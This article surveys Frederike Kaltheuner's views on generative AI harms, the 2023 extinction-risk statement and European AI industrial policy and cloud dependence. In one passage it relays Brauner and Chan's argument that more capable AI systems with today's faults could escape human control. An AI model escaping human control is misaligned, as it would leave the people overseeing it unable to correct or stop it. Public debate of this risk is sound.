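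Human Rights Watch also published the essay on its website that October. Besides the federal data law, the three wanted Congress to consider banning police use of facial recognition and to repeal Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024. The three also asked for stronger export controls, research into whether the restrictions on Chinese companies were working, and public money for experiments such as Decidim, Barcelona's platform that lets residents take part in decisions.

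### The division on generative AI

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bacciarelli, not Kaltheuner, gave the division's fullest known response during this period. In a May 2023 interview for Human Rights Watch, she said generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, largely extended older concerns about surveillance, discrimination and lack of accountability. Companies had trained their models on people's words and pictures without asking them. OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of toxic material to a firm that paid some workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour.

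Bacciarelli wanted companies to show that they had dealt with human rights risks before releasing a product, and to let independent researchers examine their training data. She did not trust companies to regulate themselves and wanted governments to turn the UN Guiding Principles into binding law. She mentioned the EU AI Act, which was still going through the legislative process, only briefly, wondering whether its proposal on copyright in generative AI would go far enough.

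In an April 2023 newsletter, Human Rights Watch (2023) listed other parts of its AI work that had little to do with chatbots, on secret algorithms that set gig workers' pay, facial recognition in public places, and weapons that choose and attack targets without real human control.

### "Whose extinction?"

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

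In *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, an MIT Technology Review newsletter of 9 June (Ryan-Mosley, 2023), Kaltheuner responded to warnings about AI and human extinction. "Whose extinction? Extinction of the entire human race?" she asked. She found the warnings "a bit cynical" because, in her view, AI was already harming historically marginalised people. She suggested concentrating on known risks instead of speculating about future ones. She was particularly worried about "absolutely reckless use cases of generative AI", such as chatbots for mental health therapy, which the technology was not designed to provide.

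Her argument, made in a few sentences of a journalist's article, was about priorities, and she gave no estimate there of how likely a catastrophe is. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went further in the same newsletter, calling talk of AI as an agent a "diversion tactic".

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, answered this kind of criticism that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry, which makes cynicism a poor explanation for the statement as a whole. They also argued that present and future harms share some causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. For example, a health system meant to give care to those who needed it most used past spending to measure need, so it discriminated against Black patients,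 on whom hospitals had spent less. Another cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing products before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan thought that more capable systems with the same faults could escape human control, and that independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both problems.

They were right about competition and audits, and Bacciarelli had asked for similar scrutiny. The two kinds of work have less in common when a system does what its owners intend. The surveillance platform in Xinjiang already does what the police want, and the people being monitored need legal protection from the police. Brauner and Chan accepted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

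A simple answer to Kaltheuner's question is that human extinction would also kill the marginalised people she was worried about, and nobody could compensate them afterwards. Even a fairly small chance of it would deserve serious work. Her objection is stronger against leaders who talk about extinction while doing nothing about the harm their products cause now.

Kaltheuner is not known to have commented on the UK AI Safety Summit, held that November. The AI Now Institute, where she later worked, joined other groups there in calling for regulation of well-established harms, according to its *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, but this is not evidence of her own view.

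Governments have since moved somewhat closer to the priorities she recommended. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris they gave existential risk less attention than in the two previous years, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. However, losing control of AI systems is a more practical concern than it was when she spoke. In June 2023 the best-known systems were chatbots that answered questions, while leading models now also work as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Her warning about therapy has proved relevant, because many people now turn to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support.

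## What has she argued about European AI policy at the AI Now Institute?

Since 2024, Kaltheuner has argued that Europe could spend heavily on AI and end up more dependent on American technology companies. She has made this argument mostly at the AI Now Institute.

In February 2025 she was the AI Now Institute's senior EU and global governance lead, according to the Financial Times. By May 2026 she was a senior adviser on AI industrial policy and competition in the EU, according to re:publica. She also comments regularly for the German edition of MIT Technology Review and has founded a consulting firm, new possible, which advises multilateral organisations, governments, foundations and companies on technology strategy and regulation. The firm's clients are not known, so it is hard to tell whether any of them has a stake in the policies she writes about.

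AI industrial policy is public investment, procurement and regulation meant to build up a country's or region's AI economy. European politicians increasingly justify it on the grounds of digital sovereignty, the ability to run and govern digital infrastructure without depending on foreign companies.

### Public money and its conditions

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for an extra €800 billion a year of public and private investment in the EU. He treated Europe's lack of large cloud companies and leading AI models as a sign of wider decline. A month later the institute published the essay collection *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024). Kaltheuner wrote the lead chapter, *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy* (2024), with Kak, Myers West and Leevi Saari, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam and a fellow at the institute.

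Kaltheuner and her co-authors doubted that investing in AI would make Europe much richer, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected only modest productivity gains. His estimate is now a weak guide because it came before today's AI agents. Their question about who would receive the gains has held up better. A few companies, most of them American, control the computing power, data, capital and sales channels that AI start-ups need. She and her co-authors expected much of the governments' money to reach those companies if it came without conditions.

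Their main cautionary example was the European Chips Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. In another chapter, Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk showed that governments had attached no social or environmental conditions to the subsidies. The public had no part in the negotiations and could not examine the resulting agreements.

Kaltheuner and colleagues wanted any company that receives public money, land, water or energy to meet binding conditions on accountability, climate and labour. Trade unions, civil society groups and affected communities would help write the conditions, and governments would have to show whether companies met them. They included climate because data centres already used a fifth of Ireland's electricity.

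They were less definite about what the money should buy. They thought it risky to build computing clusters for training very large models, because a government cannot easily put them to other uses. Other contributors suggested publicly funded alternatives to American infrastructure, or linking smaller European clouds instead of backing national champions.

Each condition attached to a subsidy makes it less attractive, and a government that sets many must accept that some companies will build elsewhere. Maximilian Negele, an AI governance researcher at Oxford who debated Kaltheuner in 2026, complained that European politicians had promised to save the climate and the economy at once and had been reluctant to explain the trade-offs to voters. But a subsidy without conditions has drawbacks too, and the Chips Act made it hard for the public to find out what they were.

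In November 2024 Kaltheuner and Saari started a newsletter for the institute, the *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*. The following month she wrote an article for the Heinrich Böll Foundation on what the Commission's new focus meant for Green and left-of-centre parties. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, the *Monitor* argued that cheaper training would not end the concentration of market power. Many people had hoped it would let smaller players catch up.

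### Paris and Berlin

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, European governments and companies committed about €200 billion to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, promised to reduce bureaucracy. Soon afterwards the EU dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI.

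Kaltheuner told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had briefly made Europeans think they could compete, but "Vance just dumped water all over that." The report also appeared as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Kak and Myers West objected in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race was pushing the public interest aside.

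France and Germany held a Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin that November and announced €12 billion in private investment pledges. Kaltheuner is not known to have commented on it. The Jacques Delors Centre's *European Tech Sovereignty Requires Digital Leverage, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2025) made a criticism close to hers, that the organisers had focused on how much infrastructure Europe can build rather than who controls it.

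On 20 May 2026 she spoke at re:publica in a session called "AI Industrial Policy, Done Right", with Carsten Jung and Elisabeth Nöfer. Two weeks later she and Saari began a series on Europe's AI market for Tech Policy Press, an online magazine.

### Start-ups that rent their intelligence

In *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (2026), Kaltheuner and Saari argued that Europe's dependence on American AI models would be a problem even if nobody ever cut off access to them. In June 2026 the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its most advanced models, and many Europeans concluded that relying on American models was dangerous because Washington could switch them off.

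Kaltheuner and Saari used the example of Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers build websites and apps by describing them to a chatbot. Investors valued it at $6.6 billion. Lovable sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google, so those companies can raise its costs or change how its product behaves. They can also compete with it. In April, images posted on X appeared to show that Anthropic had built its own app maker. Kaltheuner and Saari feared that European start-ups would act as outsourced research departments, taking the risk of finding out what sells before a supplier copies the product or buys the company.

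The Commission counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, worth a combined €161 billion. Kaltheuner and Saari pointed out that this shows where companies have their headquarters, not where the money ends up. The criticism is good, but they had no figure of their own for how much of Lovable's revenue goes to American suppliers, and said only that such companies pay out "a substantial share". They also used Spotify as a warning, since it runs on another company's cloud and has fought Apple for years over App Store fees. Yet Spotify has remained a large Swedish company throughout, so a dependent company can still bring Europe a great deal of money.

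### How AI keeps Europe hooked on US cloud

In *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) used the German translation company DeepL to explain why building European models, the usual answer to Lovable's problem, may not be enough. DeepL develops its own models in a Swedish data centre. It processed customers' data on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, and advertised this to customers who cared about privacy and sovereignty. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

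Many people saw this as a betrayal. Kaltheuner and Saari thought DeepL had little choice. Multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, and sending data to southern Sweden and back takes too long for live voice translation. Building data centres around the world would have left DeepL with heavy debt just before it planned to sell shares to the public. AWS also runs a marketplace where large companies already buy their software.

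Their general argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training takes a huge number of chips in one place for a limited time. Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes chips that are close to users and available at all times, for as long as people use the product. Europe's strategy since 2025 has concentrated on training, including plans for "gigafactories" full of AI chips. In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (2026), Saari and Boxi Wu used the term "handover blindness" for policymakers' tendency to focus on where a model is trained and forget that it will then move to a commercial cloud.

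Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held more than two-thirds of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to the EUISS, the EU's security research agency. Kaltheuner and Saari argued that growing demand for AI strengthens these companies further.

Most customers want proprietary models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The companies that make these models rely on the three big cloud companies for money and chips, and sell the models through them. European cloud companies cannot get a copy to run. Even SAP's "sovereign" version of OpenAI's service for Germany runs on Microsoft's cloud. So when the EU persuades more businesses to use AI, much of the new spending goes to the three big cloud companies and helps pay for the next generation of models.

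European clouds can run open-weight models, which anyone may download. But the largest ones need expensive dedicated chips, which a European provider must buy before it has the customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own such chips and can use any spare ones themselves. When the article came out, the largest model the German provider IONOS offered had last led its field in mid-2024. The French provider Scaleway was furthest ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. Customers who want the newest models go elsewhere, so the European providers still have no reason to buy the chips.

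Europe could build the capacity anyway, but American AI companies are the only customers big enough to fill it. Kaltheuner and Saari cited Apto, an Italian data centre project, backed by the European Investment Fund, that turned to large AI companies as its main clients. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has supported smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Nscale so that it depends less on a few American buyers. Many of those cloud companies now rent their chips to American companies too.

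The argument is convincing for companies like DeepL that need to serve the whole world, although Kaltheuner and Saari inferred some of DeepL's motives from its situation. It is weaker for a ministry or hospital whose users are all in one country. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best proprietary ones, and a smaller open-weight model on a European cloud may be good enough for summarising documents or answering routine questions. The main obstacle in these cases is what buyers choose, which governments can change through their own purchasing.

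The Dutch non-profit SOMO found that 11 of 12 leading generative AI start-ups relied on Nvidia's chips, Euronews (2025) reported. This supports the general picture but is not fully independent evidence, because Margarida Silva, who wrote the study, had also written for the institute's 2024 collection.

### What she would do about it

Kaltheuner and Saari left their remedies for the third part of the series, which they were still writing in July 2026. Kaltheuner described some of them that month in a debate with Negele that Jahangir moderated for Tech Policy Press (*Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, 2026).

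Above all, she recommended that Europe reshape the market before investing in it. She saw no good reason to let the same companies run clouds, make models and sell the applications built on them. She wanted customers to be able to switch easily between models and providers. She also wanted policymakers to plan for several possible futures and favour measures that would help in most of them.

Separating the layers would help Lovable more than DeepL. Lovable would be safer if Google could not both supply it and compete with it, but DeepL would still need a cloud with worldwide reach, which only American companies would have. Easier switching also has limits, since Kaltheuner and Saari had written that customers might be unable to leave even if all the systems worked together perfectly. Kaltheuner also told Negele that regulators had found strong evidence of cloud providers abusing their position,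 whereas the June article had said only that competition authorities were still investigating some of the providers' practices.

Negele had written *Europe 2031* with seven others, a fictional scenario in which Europe falls behind in AI and loses most of its economic and political power. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe host about 15 percent of the world's computing power by 2031, and Negele would let American companies build it if European ones did not. He argued that sovereignty depends on whether somebody else can "pull the rug from under you". If Washington cut off access to American models, Europe could threaten to shut down American data centres on its soil.

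Kaltheuner calculated that this would take as much extra electricity as Germany used in 2024. She also thought the plan relied on too many assumptions. Models would have to keep improving, the leaders would have to stay well ahead of everyone else, and customers would have to be willing to pay full price for the best models, which she believes investors currently subsidise. If models became interchangeable instead, Europe would have taken a huge gamble, possibly with people's pensions. Negele replied that his group had not proposed spending public money or pensions on data centres.

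Models have continued to improve quickly since then, so her doubt on that point looks weak. It is much less certain that the leaders can stay ahead and charge high prices. But even if they can't, Negele rightly argued, a country needs computing power to run models, whoever makes them. Kaltheuner came close to agreeing when she said that if models became interchangeable, most of the profit would go to whoever owned the computers. That is a reason for Europe to want more data centres, provided Europeans own them.

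She was more persuasive in arguing against treating data centres as a bargaining chip with Washington. She compared the idea to the belief that trade in energy would keep Russia from going to war, and doubted that economic interests would restrain Washington. Shutting down the data centres would also hurt the Europeans who rely on them. Still, if Europe could take control of the machines, it could run open-weight models on them, which is better than having no machines.

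### What the EU has chosen

The EU has so far mostly done what Kaltheuner warned against. Its AI Continent Action Plan and Apply AI Strategy focus on computing power for training and on getting businesses to use AI. In June 2026 the Commission went further by proposing a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act.

The cloud proposal aims to triple Europe's capacity and reserve a small part of public sector demand for European providers. It would also sort cloud and AI systems into four levels of sovereignty and security, so that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public services, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. This partly addresses her concern about control, but in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026), she and Saari called the package's view of the market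 "two-dimensional" because it adds supply and demand without changing the American companies' position between them. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the proposals before they become law.

Others think the EU already worries too much about sovereignty. Meyers (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, argued that reducing dependence is only half the task, and that Europe also has to become more competitive. CEPA's *Stormy Clouds* pointed to the lower costs and better security of large clouds, and warned against a transatlantic "cloud war". The Brussels research centre CSDS (2025) thought that plans for a complete European set of AI technologies overestimate the EU's resources. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argued that no state can lead in everything, so countries should aim to have real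 choices and become indispensable in a few areas.

Kaltheuner could accept much of this. She and Saari took no position on how much Europe should build, and she wants switching to be easy, which also means wanting real choices. She disagrees mainly about whether ordinary pro-business reforms would be enough. Negele thought they would achieve most of what was needed, and recommended more capital for growing companies, easier hiring and simpler rules. Those reforms might well have produced more companies like DeepL, but they would not have given DeepL a European alternative to AWS in 2026.

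*The Sovereignty Narratives That Don't Help Europe*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, endorsed her and Saari's account of the cloud but doubted that governments could fix the problem. It described the EU as too fragmented and slow, and concluded that private investors would have to act instead. This is a serious objection to large public building projects, but it applies less to competition law, where the Commission can act for the whole EU. However, Kaltheuner and her co-authors had written in 2024 that years of competition cases against the big technology companies had done little to reduce their market power.
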